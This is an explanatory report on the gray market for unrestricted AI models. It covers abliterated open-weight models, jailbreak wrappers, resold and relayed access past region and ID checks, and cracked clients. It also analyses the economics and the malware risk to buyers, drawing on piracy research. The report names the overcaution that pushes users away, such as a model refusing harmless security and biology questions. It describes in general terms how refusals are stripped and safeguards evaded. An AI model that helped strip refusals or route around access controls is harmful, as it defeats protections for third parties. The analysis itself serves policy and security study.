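# Demand for Unrestricted AI Models: The Gray Market and the Risks to Its Buyers

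## What is restricted and what is sold around the restrictions

Large language models are programs that answer questions and write text and computer code. The companies behind the best-known ones (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini) turn away some would-be customers and train the models to refuse some requests. An unofficial trade serves people who run into these limits. It offers altered models, mainstream chatbots packaged with a trick for getting around their refusals, access through somebody else's account, and programs that supposedly unlock paid features for free. Part of the trade is lawful but unwelcome to the AI companies, and part is criminal, which makes it a gray market. Some sellers also defraud their customers or infect their computers with malware.

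### Behavior restrictions and access restrictions

A behavior restriction limits what a model will do. Developers create most of these limits in training, by teaching the model when and how to refuse, and many add filters that check requests and answers. Both methods are imperfect. NPR's May 2026 article *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that some harmful requests get through, while users complain that chatbots refuse innocuous ones.

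Computer security is a good example, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the security requests that Claude blocks into work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and "dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability. A company may want to exploit a vulnerability in its own systems before a criminal does. Claude blocked both kinds of work by default, but defenders could apply to have the dual-use block lifted.

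Access restrictions, such as prices, region blocks, identity checks and license terms, limit who may use a model. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, among other places, and in September 2025 it extended that rule to companies more than half owned by firms with headquarters in an unsupported region, wherever they operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Anthropic did this because governments could compel such companies to hand over data or help intelligence services, and because the companies could use Claude to train competing models. Blocked firms had also been gaining access through foreign subsidiaries. When the policy in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* was about to take effect on November 12, 2026, Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI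 ban* (2026) pointed out that the ban dated from 2025.

To enforce rules like these, a company has to know who its users are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. It also says that opening an account from an unsupported location can lead to a ban. Reselling access without permission can also trigger an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). In the same article, some users reported losing their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others reported keeping theirs. These reports are anecdotal, and Anthropic had published no totals.

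The two kinds of restriction can also be combined, so that a customer who passes an access check gets a looser behavior limit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has worked this way since October 2026, with three tiers of permission for security work. The program excludes the free plan. An independent researcher who shows a government ID can apply for the lowest tier, which covers tasks such as malware analysis. Developing exploits requires a higher tier that is open only to organizations, and high demand was making its review take longer than the two-week target. Anthropic warns that even approved users should expect some blocks on permitted work. Some people with honest purposes are therefore still restricted, but the program's rules don't show how many of them buy something unofficial.

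### The four goods on offer

Buyers look for different things depending on which restriction they face. Someone whose request was refused wants a model that will answer it, while someone in a blocked country may be content with the ordinary model, including its refusals, and only need another way to access it.

| Good | What the seller supplies | Restriction it gets round | What the buyer must trust |
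|---|---|---|---|
| Modified open-weight model | A model that seldom refuses, for download or as a hosted service | Behavior | A file, or a server if the seller hosts the model |
| Jailbreak wrapper | A chatbot that forwards each request to a mainstream model together with a jailbreak | Behavior, and sometimes access | A server |
| Resold access | A mainstream model, through the seller's own, pooled or stolen accounts | Access | A server |
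| Cracked or fake client | An AI application with its payment checks or limits removed, or so the seller claims | Access, chiefly price | An installer |

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Versions altered so that they seldom refuse requests are mostly free on model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download models. Hugging Face is the largest. The person who removed the refusals is often not the person who supplies the file. 10a Labs (2026) surveyed Hugging Face in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* and found that only 24% of the accounts producing such models also repackaged models into the compressed formats that run on home computers. A downloader may therefore be relying on two strangers. Some sellers instead keep the model on their own servers and charge for its use. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards,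 One Company Is Building a Model*, described a start-up in Palo Alto that does this openly, advertising a model for offensive security work that other models refuse. The company told Wright that its models still refuse to write about self-harm or produce text describing child sexual abuse.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, describes an arms race in which developers strengthen their defenses and users find new prompts. The seller of a jailbreak wrapper finds those prompts for customers for a fee. Customers see a chatbot with its own name and may not know which model is answering. A product's name is a poor guide to the model behind it. 10a Labs found hacking tools on the code-sharing site GitHub whose makers had used an existing uncensored model without modifying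 it and supplied the malicious part through prompts, connections to other tools and interface design.

Resold access usually runs through a relay, a service that passes requests to the provider through accounts the seller controls. A relay puts a stranger between the user and the provider who can read every request and choose which model answers it, and it does nothing to remove refusals. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cited reports that large Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had instead reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

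The amount of money in the resale trade is hard to estimate. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese article on Claude account bans, reports, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its terms. TMTPost calculates this as roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure includes every kind of breach and excludes customers Anthropic never caught, so it does not measure the size of the resale trade.

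Comparing a cracked chatbot client with ordinary pirated software is slightly misleading, because the client is only the program on the user's own machine. A photo editor runs on the buyer's computer, so a crack that disables the license check can deliver the whole product. A hosted chatbot runs on the provider's servers, which control what each account may do. Altering the client may unlock a feature or two that run locally, but it cannot by itself produce a paid subscription. If a "cracked" client does give access to a paid model, it must be using somebody's account. Otherwise, the buyer has installed an unknown program without getting the paid model.

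### Four meanings of "uncensored"

Sellers and users apply the word "uncensored" to four different things, and a claim about one of them often fails for the others.

In the oldest sense of the term, an unrestricted model is a base model. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of writing to continue text, then teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A base model is the model before that second stage. Nobody has trained it to refuse requests or to be a useful assistant, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

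One kind of unrestricted model is a base model fine-tuned on data without refusals. Eric Hartford, a developer who published several early examples, explains in *Uncensored Models* that many open models of 2023 learned conversation from text that ChatGPT had written. Some of that text contained refusals, so the new models learned when to refuse and how to word it. A model trained without those refusals is much less likely to learn to refuse.

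Other models have edited weights. The developer trains the model to refuse, and someone later alters its parameters so that it largely stops refusing. This is usually called abliteration. People also merge uncensored models with ones that reason better, which makes it harder to trace a given file's origins.

In the last sense, an "uncensored" model is an ordinary model behind a jailbreak, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The product stops working if the provider blocks the prompt or closes the account, whereas a model file on the user's own disk keeps working.

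Some models have safeguards so weak that buyers hardly need these workarounds. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the difference is large.

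Users can remove refusals from an open-weight model because refusing is a learned behavior, not a separate component. It is stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that hold everything else the model has learned. When a company hosts its own model and keeps the weights private, outsiders can only send requests, and the company can filter both the requests and the responses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further or edit the weights directly. The download does not include the filters on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take them back. 10a Labs found that deleting a model from a hub achieves little once others have repackaged it, because their copies remain under different accounts and on different sites.

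### Harm by buyers and harm to buyers

Most public worry about unrestricted models concerns misuse by buyers. NPR reports that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. It also reports that a crime forum user who wanted an AI to make scam calls got advice on removing its guardrails. 10a Labs linked 1,643 GitHub applications to uncensored models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. An automated classifier assigned these labels in a single pass, and no human checked them. NPR's interviewees also mention legitimate uses, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

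Buyers can themselves be victims of fraud, theft and malware. When Cisco Talos researchers tried to buy FraudGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals, the seller gave them a login that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of the login page. Other would-be customers reported the same experience, and Talos concluded that there was no product. Talos also warns that a downloaded model file can contain code that runs when the user loads it.

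The two harms, misuse and fraud, do not rise and fall together, because misuse requires a product that works at least a little and fraud does not. A thief may do better with an empty installer than with a real model, which costs money to run. A novelist who wants an unrestricted model because a chatbot refused to write a murder scene is no threat to anybody, but is as exposed to a bad download as a criminal is. Every place where people look for such a model may add to what security researchers call the "attack surface", the points at which an attacker can reach a victim.

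Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, told NPR that some altered models respond with cheerful encouragement when a user talks of building a bomb, and that this might draw an isolated person further into such plans. That person could be both a victim of the model and a danger to others.

### From hobby to retail trade, 2023–2026

The first widely used uncensored fine-tunes appeared in the spring of 2023. Hartford defended them by arguing that American popular culture is not the only culture, that fiction needs villains, and that a program on one's own computer should do what its owner wants. WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, followed that summer. People therefore used "uncensored" from the start for both a hobbyist's free download and a paid service on a crime forum.

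Weight editing followed in 2024. That June, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that refusal depends on a surprisingly simple feature of a model's internal workings. Hobbyists soon turned the finding into software. Editing a model this way still took some expertise until November 2025, when an automated tool came into use. Over the following months, the output of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose almost fourfold, by 10a Labs' count.

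By 2026, unrestricted models were on sale. Anthropic's Fable 5 model, released in June, annoyed many customers by refusing harmless questions about security and biology. At the end of August, the Palo Alto start-up began selling an altered version of GLM-5.3, weeks after the original came out. Wright thought it was aiming at developers with such complaints. He quotes an investor who predicted a "grey market" of companies selling effectively jailbroken models.

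By November, official suppliers and hosts had begun to respond, but unevenly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that on November 20 OpenAI would start screening outside services that give users direct access to its models. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that thousands of other uncensored models were still on the site.

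## The economic argument: why restrictions could expose users to attack

The claim that restrictions expose users to attack rests on four premises. Even if all four are true, they show only that restrictions do some harm, and their benefits may outweigh it.

| Premise | Main objection | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions leave demand unmet | Refused users may lose interest, rephrase the request or ask a rival official product | Records of what the same people do after a refusal |
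| Some of these users go to unofficial sellers | They may do without, or may have used unofficial products already | Unofficial use before and after a new restriction, among people it affects and people it does not |
| Unofficial sellers are more often dishonest | Sellers who want repeat custom have a reason to be honest, and hobbyists give many models away | Random purchases and downloads, with checks for fraud and malware |
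| Their buyers are less protected | People who run unofficial models may know more about computers and take more care | Infection rates and losses among users with similar skills and habits |

### What refused users do next

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used this variation to estimate how a refusal affects whether users send another message in the same conversation. Thirteen estimates, each for one model and one set of conversations, were precise enough to interpret. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparisons that ignore what people asked exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway. When Kireyev adjusted for this, the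 gap for one model shrank from 21 points to 3.

Persistence after a refusal is a better sign of unmet demand than leaving the conversation, which is weak evidence because the user may have lost interest. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. However, Kireyev's data came from two research services that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the logs do not record where users went afterwards.

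Many probably went to another official chatbot. The 170 active users in a small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), had used an average of 2.83 AI chat platforms in six months, and only 17.6% had used one. Someone Claude refuses may therefore already have a ChatGPT account. This objection is weaker when every major company refuses the same request, or when none of them serves the user's country.

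In 2026, new national rules on AI companions took effect in China, and several large providers restricted or retired the companions that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89 posts and more than 3,000 comments and replies about the change on the social network RedNote. Some users stayed with their companions, some moved to other services or tried to rebuild the companion elsewhere, and some gave up. Running a companion on one's own computer took equipment and skill that many lacked. The study shows that restrictions displace some users, but it was not designed to measure how often this happens, and a user who moves to another service has not necessarily gone to the gray market.

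Gomes (2026) argues more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes demand to places with less oversight. Among other evidence, Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade bans. But a prohibited tool may well be ordinary ChatGPT, so the figure is little help in estimating how many people turn to unofficial sellers.

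### A model of the choice

A simple formula shows what the decision depends on. A user goes unofficial when

B − p − qL > R

where B is the value of the unrestricted product to that user, p is its price, q is the chance of an attack and L is the loss if one happens. R is the value of the best official product still available, after paying for it. An access restriction can reduce R to zero for someone in a blocked country. A behavior restriction lowers R only for people whose requests it blocks, and may not lower it much if a rival company will answer them. L is larger for somebody who keeps a cryptocurrency wallet or an employer's passwords on the same computer.

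Users make decisions based on their estimate of q, but the harm they face depends on its actual value. The following example uses only invented figures to show why this difference matters.

Suppose 1,000 honest users each get $40 a year of value from an official chatbot. An unrestricted product would be worth $50 to them and cost $10, and they believe it carries a 2% chance of an attack costing $500. They therefore value it at $50 − $10 − (0.02 × $500) = $30 and stay with the official chatbot. A tighter restriction then cuts the official chatbot's value to $20, and all of them switch. If the real chance of an attack is 5%, their expected losses from attacks total 1,000 × 0.05 × $500 = $25,000 a year.

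The same restriction blocks 20 acts of misuse a year, each of which would have cost its victims $5,000. Some of the people it blocks will find an unofficial product and commit the misuse anyway, so the restriction's benefit depends on how many do.

| Invented case | Misuse prevented | Attacks on displaced users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the misusers go ahead anyway; 5% chance of attack | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
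| Nine in ten go ahead anyway; 5% chance of attack | $10,000 | $25,000 | −$15,000 |
| Half go ahead anyway; 12% chance of attack | $50,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 |

If the chance of attack is 5%, the restriction's benefits equal its harms when three quarters of the misusers find a substitute. The restriction is most useful when misuse is very harmful and hard to carry out with unofficial tools, and least useful when determined misusers switch easily and many harmless users follow them into a dangerous market.

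The 1,000 honest users also made a mistake. At the real 5% risk, the unofficial product was worth only $50 − $10 − $25 = $15 to them, less than the $20 they would have got by staying. Accurate information about the risk would have kept them all with the official chatbot. The comparison leaves out some losses, including the value honest users lose through refusals even if they stay, and the harm an infected computer can do to other people.

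### How cheats drive out honest sellers

The chance of an attack depends on who is selling, and an economic theory suggests that unofficial markets attract dishonest sellers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether a car is defective and buyers do not. Good and bad cars then have to sell at the same price, so anyone selling a good car gets a poor deal.

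In Akerlof's example, put in round figures, cars are worth anything from $0 to $100 to their owners, and buyers value each car at one and a half times that. If buyers could see each car's quality, every car would sell. But they can't, and at a price of $60 only owners whose cars are worth less than $60 to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $30 to its owner and $45 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $60. If the price falls to $45, owners withdraw the better cars and the average drops again. The same thing happens at any price, so trade collapses even though every car has a willing buyer and seller. Akerlof counted this lost business as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

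In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio applied the theory to open chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. They argued that it fits these channels even better than it fits the used-car market. Customers could not get refunds, and a seller with a bad reputation could return under a new name. Honest sellers had no convincing way to prove their honesty, since a screenshot of a bank balance is easy to fake. Software was especially risky because it could carry a hidden payload. Researchers had already found phishing kits that secretly sent a copy of the stolen data to the kit's author.

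Herley and Florêncio called the cost of these cheats a "ripper tax", after the slang for a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing. In their illustration, a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and a genuine one yields $35 of fraud. Buyers who insist on doubling their money need an average return of $7 per card, so only one card in five is genuine. Herley and Florêncio deduced this 80% rate of cheating from asking prices and assumptions about what buyers demand, and none of the studies they relied on had confirmed a sale.

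The theory needs some adjustment for unrestricted AI, because part of the quality is visible. A buyer can find out with a few questions whether a chatbot answers what others refuse, but not whether the server keeps the conversations or the installer has copied the passwords saved in the browser. Someone who makes money from stolen passwords can also give the product away, while an honest relay has to pay for every answer, so the thief can undercut the relay as long as the thefts bring in enough money. On this reasoning, a suspiciously cheap service deserves more caution than an expensive one, although price alone doesn't prove that a service is safe or malicious.

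### What keeps some sellers honest

The lemons theory alone doesn't explain why criminal markets have lasted so long. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licensing as protections for buyers, and criminal forums have developed rough equivalents. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion et al., 2026) examines 491 threads on a Russian-language cybercrime forum about crypters, programs that hide malware from antivirus software. Sellers there post deposits and build reputation scores, and buyers can use guarantors or escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers.

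These arrangements help, but experienced forum members still estimated that most crypter sellers were scammers or did unacceptable work. People who needed the service only once were especially exposed, because they had no long-standing relationship with a trusted seller. A person looking for an uncensored chatbot after a single annoying refusal is in much the same position, and probably isn't shopping on a forum with escrow.

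Reputation has a similar weakness. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016), a study of forums for stolen card data, describes how hard sellers must work to earn a good reputation. This gives established sellers something to lose, but it also makes it hard for honest newcomers to get started. Cheated buyers could do little except leave a bad rating. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) adds that market participants can abuse reputation systems, and that administrators often control the money in escrow, in which case buyers have to trust the administrator as well as the seller.

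Repeat business probably does more to keep sellers honest. Herley and Florêncio thought that buyers who found a reliable partner would keep going back, which would leave the open channels to beginners and the people who cheat them. An operator who depends on monthly subscriptions has a reason to keep the relay working. But customers can punish only the abuses they notice, so the operator could answer every request promptly and sell the conversations for years without losing a customer.

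Free open-weight models are a stronger reply to the lemons theory, because a hobbyist who publishes one isn't selling anything, and strangers can examine the file and warn each other about it. Repackaging weakens this reply. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, each repackaged 2.4 times on average, for a total of more than 8,000 further versions. Converting a model to another format changes the file, so inspecting the original does not automatically cover the conversion, and somebody has to inspect the version that people actually download. The security company Gen Digital makes the same point about cracked Mac software, where every new upload is another opportunity to add malware.

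### Why a buyer may ignore a true warning

Antivirus software should protect buyers from some of these files, but only if they believe its warnings. Users of cracked software have a reason to doubt them, because antivirus software may flag a crack for tampering with another program even if it does nothing else. Users learn to expect a warning, and the seller can tell them in advance to ignore it.

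Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user thinks 5% of downloads are malicious and that antivirus software flags 90% of the malicious ones. If the user believes that it flags only 10% of harmless files, a warning raises the user's estimate of the chance of malware from 5% to 32%. If the user believes that it flags 80% of harmless cracks, the same warning raises the estimate to less than 6%. Ignoring the warning is fairly reasonable given that belief, though the belief may be badly wrong.

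There is some old evidence that users often override correct security warnings. Krebs on Security (2011) reported figures from the antivirus service Immunet, whose users could restore files that the program had quarantined. Among files that more than ten people had restored as false alarms, about 90% turned out to be real malware. When the company could ask users why they had restored a file, they almost always said it was a crack or something pirated. Avast's *Thinking of making an exception to your antivirus?* likewise describes users who saw a correct warning about cracked software and told the program to make an exception. Gen Digital found installation guides with instructions for defeating the Mac's built-in security.

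All of this evidence comes from antivirus companies, which have an interest in people heeding their warnings. The mechanism is still plausible, and people who install a cracked AI client have to trust it in the same way. The mechanism applies less to an unofficial chatbot on a website, because antivirus software has no installer to scan and the buyer may never see a warning.

### The "iron law of prohibition"

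People who think restrictions backfire sometimes compare them to drug prohibition. The drug-policy writer Richard Cowan described the "iron law of prohibition" in a 1986 essay: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become" (quoted in Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?*, 2023). Smugglers want to fit as many doses as possible in a small package, so they prefer spirits to beer and fentanyl to heroin. In 2017, the public health scholars Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis revived the idea to explain the spread of fentanyl.

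Keith Humphreys, a psychiatry professor at Stanford, told Undark that the law was an "opinion with no empirical foundation". Caulkins and Humphreys (2023), in *New Drugs, Old Misery*, point out that cannabis became much stronger after legalization. Illegal cannabis that police seized before 2000 averaged no more than 5% THC, its main psychoactive ingredient, while licensed stores soon sold flower products that averaged over 20%. They also credit law enforcement with ending several early outbreaks of illegal fentanyl and so delaying its spread until about 2015. Beletsky has conceded that the law is not ironclad but still considers it a useful rule of thumb.

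Whether or not the law holds for drugs, it fits AI models poorly. A model file costs almost nothing to copy and has no bulk to hide, and removing its refusals doesn't make it smaller. Enforcement therefore doesn't give anyone the reason smugglers have to prefer a more potent product.

Resold access is a little closer to the drug trade, because every answer uses computing power that someone must pay for. Jonathan Caulkins, a public policy professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Undark that strict enforcement can also lead to higher prices and lower purity. A relay operator who keeps losing accounts might similarly save money by passing off a cheap model as an expensive one.

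A study of Marion County, Indiana, which Undark also describes, offers a more useful comparison. After police seized opioids, fatal overdoses rose nearby for up to three weeks, presumably because customers had lost a supplier they knew and turned to strangers. Closing a well-run relay could likewise send its customers to a worse one. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, since people who already have a working file don't need another supplier.

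## What studies of pirated software found about malware

Researchers have looked for malware in pirated software for about twenty years, so software piracy is the best-measured comparison for the unofficial AI trade. Much of their work concerns cracks and key generators. A key generator creates a product key that the pirated program will accept.

Some researchers scanned pirated programs, some monitored people's computers and some compared countries. Microsoft, which has an interest in discouraging piracy, paid for several of the best-known studies, and some of the percentages it published mean less than they seem to.

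### Scans of pirated programs

*The Risks of Obtaining and Using Pirated Software* (Gantz, Christiansen and Gillen, 2006) is a study by the market research firm IDC, sponsored by Microsoft. In August 2006, IDC tested 98 websites that offered ways to run Windows XP and Microsoft Office without a license, and a quarter of them tried to install malicious or unwanted software on the visitor's computer. Microsoft's security team then downloaded cracks and key generators for the same two products. They found malicious or unwanted software in 13 of 116 files from websites (11%) and 55 of 94 files from peer-to-peer networks (59%), where users copy files from one another's computers. Because both sets of tools were for the same products, the fivefold gap probably had more to do with how the files reached people than with what they were for.

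Kammerstetter, Platzer and Wondracek (2012), in *Vanity, cracks and malware*, studied the trade in cracks more broadly. According to a summary by UC San Diego, they found malware in about half of the cracks and key generators they collected. They checked each file with VirusTotal, a service that ran 43 antivirus scanners. The share of files counted as malware depends heavily on how many scanners must agree. If each scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, independently of the others, about 35% of harmless files would get at least one flag. UC San Diego also overstates the result by claiming that over half of "all pirated files" carry malware, which would include films and music.

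IDC did a larger study for Microsoft in 2013 that ran 533 tests, covering 270 websites and peer-to-peer networks, 108 downloads and 155 discs. Microsoft's *Software Piracy Costs Billions in Time, Money for Consumers and Businesses* (2013) reported that 78% of the pirated software from the internet included spyware and 36% contained Trojans and adware. A Trojan is a harmful program disguised as a useful one, and adware displays unwanted advertisements. Both percentages cover only downloaded software, not all 533 tests. Microsoft nevertheless told consumers that their chance of infection was one in three.

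*Unveiling the Connection Between Malware and Pirated Software in Southeast Asian Countries*, by Iqbal, Aman and colleagues (2024), tested about 750 pirated programs with seven antivirus engines. Contractors posing as ordinary customers bought computers and discs in eight Asian countries, mostly from small shops. The researchers also downloaded popular programs from peer-to-peer networks. Infection rates averaged 34% for adware and 35% for Trojans but varied greatly by source.

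| Source | Programs | When acquired | Adware detections per 100 programs | Trojan detections per 100 programs | All detections per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computers | 230 | 2015–16 | 40 | 28 | 96 |
| Discs | 220 | 2015–16 | 52 | 59 | 117 |
| Downloads | 300 | 2022 | 9 | 16 | 26 |

The averages weight each source equally, so they mostly describe goods that small shops sold a decade ago. The downloads are newer and much closer to how people get AI software, and they had by far the lowest malware rate.

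These figures count detections, and the discs reached 117% because one program can contain several kinds of malware. Microsoft's *Cybercriminals exploit pirated software to fuel malware infections in Asia Pacific* (2017) reports that 61% of discs contained malware. These were probably the same discs, since the number of discs and computers, the eight countries and the seven antivirus engines all match. Iqbal and colleagues also treat the 96% for new computers as a buyer's probability of getting malware, although it is the number of detections per hundred programs. Microsoft, which commissioned the 2017 study, described the sellers as vendors known for pirated software, so the results are weak evidence about new computers in general.

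### False alarms, missed malware and control groups

Some of these detections may be false alarms, because antivirus software can flag harmless cracks. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of AutoKMS, a tool that activates Windows and Office illegally. They write that a copy from a trusted source is otherwise benign, but that some engines still flag it. The number of detections also varied widely between engines, from 30 to 132 per hundred programs.

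This problem affects an earlier study from the same university. For *Malware in Pirated Software*, Kumar, Madhavan and colleagues bought 194 new computers in 11 countries and found malware on 63% of them. They counted 60 strains of Trojan and 55 of "hacktool", and took the hacktools as a sign that organized criminals were collecting passwords. But AutoKMS is also a hacktool, so some of those detections may have been just the tool that got the pirated copy of Windows to run.

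Antivirus scanners also miss some malware, which is why Kumar and colleagues called their rates lower bounds. That would be right if every detection were real malware, but false alarms raise the rates. Avast described a campaign that distributed fake cracks in ZIP archives with a simple password, usually 1234, which stopped antivirus software from analyzing the files.

Neither Iqbal and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues scanned a control group of legitimate programs. Running several hundred through the same engines would have helped readers account for false alarms and see how much of the 26% or 63% was related to piracy.

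MediaPost's *One In Three 'Piracy' Sites Contains Malware* describes a study that compared 800 film and television piracy sites with 250 licensed or mainstream ones. A third of the piracy sites hosted malware, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers did not download files or click on advertisements, so they measured the malware visitors might encounter, not whether anyone's computer was infected.

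The choice of control group also matters, because piracy looks exceptionally dangerous compared with Amazon but fairly ordinary compared with other disreputable parts of the internet. The Indian School of Business' *The Piracy-Malware Nexus in India* put the risk of malware infection at 59% for piracy websites, 57% for adult industry advertisements and 53% for gambling advertisements.

### Why a share of infected files is not a user's chance of infection

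The share of cracks that contain malware can differ from the share of downloads that do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site offers 1,000 cracks and 300 of them contain malware. A researcher who picks files at random will report a rate of about 30%. But if 100 well-known, clean cracks account for 90% of downloads, the other 900 files, including all 300 infected ones, get only 10%. If those 900 are downloaded equally often, the chance that a given download contains malware is 10% × 300/900, or about 3%. If criminals push their files to the top of the list, the rate per download could instead be well above 30%. Iqbal and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing popular downloads.

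People also download more than one file. At a 3% risk per download, someone who tries 20 cracks has a 46% chance of getting at least one that contains malware, if the risks are independent. A careful user who always returns to the same source may face a much smaller risk.

A malicious download doesn't always lead to an infection, because antivirus software may block it or the user may never open it. Microsoft (2013) found that about 17% of computers worldwide encountered malware in an average quarter, while its removal tool found malware to clean up on about 0.6%. These figures show that encounter rates can be much higher than infection rates, but their ratio can't be applied directly to cracks because they cover malware from every source and come from different Microsoft products.

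The economic argument depends on how much more likely a person is to be attacked after switching to an unofficial product. Researchers have to observe people to estimate this.

### Tracking people's computers

The best attempt to do so is Telang (2018), *Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?*, which used data from volunteers in Pittsburgh who let Carnegie Mellon University monitor their Windows computers for a small monthly payment. Telang analyzed 253 of these computers during 2016. The US National Security Agency supported the work, and Telang acknowledged help from a university initiative on digital entertainment.

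Of these users, 174 had visited sites that infringe copyright and 79 had not. Both groups averaged about 1.5 malware files per person. Excluding adware, the visitors averaged 1.2 and the others 0.7. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the visitors also spent more than three times as long online.

Telang therefore compared each user with the same user in other months. This removes the effect of anything stable about a person, such as a general taste for risk. Telang also adjusted for time spent on other kinds of sites, including gambling and adult sites. In months when people spent more time on infringing sites, more malware files were found on their computers. Telang reports that doubling the time led to 20% more malware.

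That figure is slightly too high. The model uses natural logarithms, so doubling the time multiplies the main coefficient, 0.054, by 0.69. This gives 0.037 extra files a month, an increase of about 16% on the average of 0.24. Telang's second model gives about 14% after the same correction. The effect is small in absolute terms. At that rate, doubling the time would take more than two years to produce one extra malware file.

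The result is still better evidence than a file scan, because it concerns what reached real computers. But people might have visited more infringing sites in the same months that they did something else risky, which Telang did not measure. Infringing sites also include those for films and music, so the estimate isn't specific to cracks. The malware count also depended heavily on the definition of malware. Telang counted only files that at least 30% of antivirus engines flagged. Including files that fewer engines flagged would have raised the average from about 1.5 files per user to about 18.

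Telang also examined whether people who use infringing sites protect themselves better, which would weaken the case that unofficial products are dangerous to their users, and found no sign that they do. The paper's summary says they are less likely to install antivirus software, but the data don't support this, because the estimated difference was slightly smaller than its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

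A much larger data set gives a similarly modest result. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 13* (Alyias, Batchelder and colleagues, 2012) examined reports from Microsoft's security products. More than 76% of the computers that reported a key generator also reported some other threat, but this was only 10 percent higher than the average for computers reporting other threats. Every computer in this comparison had already triggered a detection, so a comparison with all computers would presumably show a bigger gap.

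### Country comparisons and the claim of proof

IDC has twice compared piracy and malware across countries. *Unlicensed Software and Cybersecurity Threats* (Gantz, Soper and colleagues, 2015), a study for the software trade group BSA, covered 81 countries. It compared the share of each country's software that was unlicensed with the share of its computers that encountered malware each quarter. The figures were 18% and 13% in the United States, and 84% and 44% in Indonesia. Across all 81 countries, the correlation was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

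Two years later, IDC's *Causes and Costs of Security Threats from Pirated Software in Europe 2017* (2017), which Microsoft sponsored, reported a correlation of 0.77 between piracy and malware across 102 countries. The R-squared was 0.60, meaning that differences in piracy could statistically account for 60% of the differences in malware. IDC conceded that correlation does not prove causation, but said that its supporting research "does prove it".

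That research consisted of tests that found malware in pirated software, like the scans above. These tests are good evidence that pirated software infects some computers. They cannot establish that piracy causes 60% of the variation in malware between countries, because countries with a lot of piracy also tend to be poorer. Poorer countries may have older computers, weaker security and less technical support, all of which could lead to more malware even if no pirated software contained any.

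The regression by Gantz and colleagues added no evidence against such explanations, although they thought it did. With a single predictor, R-squared is the square of the correlation (0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62, the figure they reported). They argued that a coincidental correlation, such as the one between ice cream sales and murders, would have little predictive value in a regression, but any coincidental correlation of 0.79 would produce the same R-squared.

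The study's table also suggests that the pattern depends heavily on the contrast between rich countries and the rest. Among the 34 countries where at least 60% of software was unlicensed, the correlation calculated from the table is only about 0.18. Nigeria had more piracy than Turkey (81% against 60%) but about half the rate of malware encounters (21% against 43%). Narrowing the range of countries weakens almost any correlation, so this doesn't show that the link is false, but it does make the 0.79 correlation a poor guide to what would happen if one country reduced piracy.

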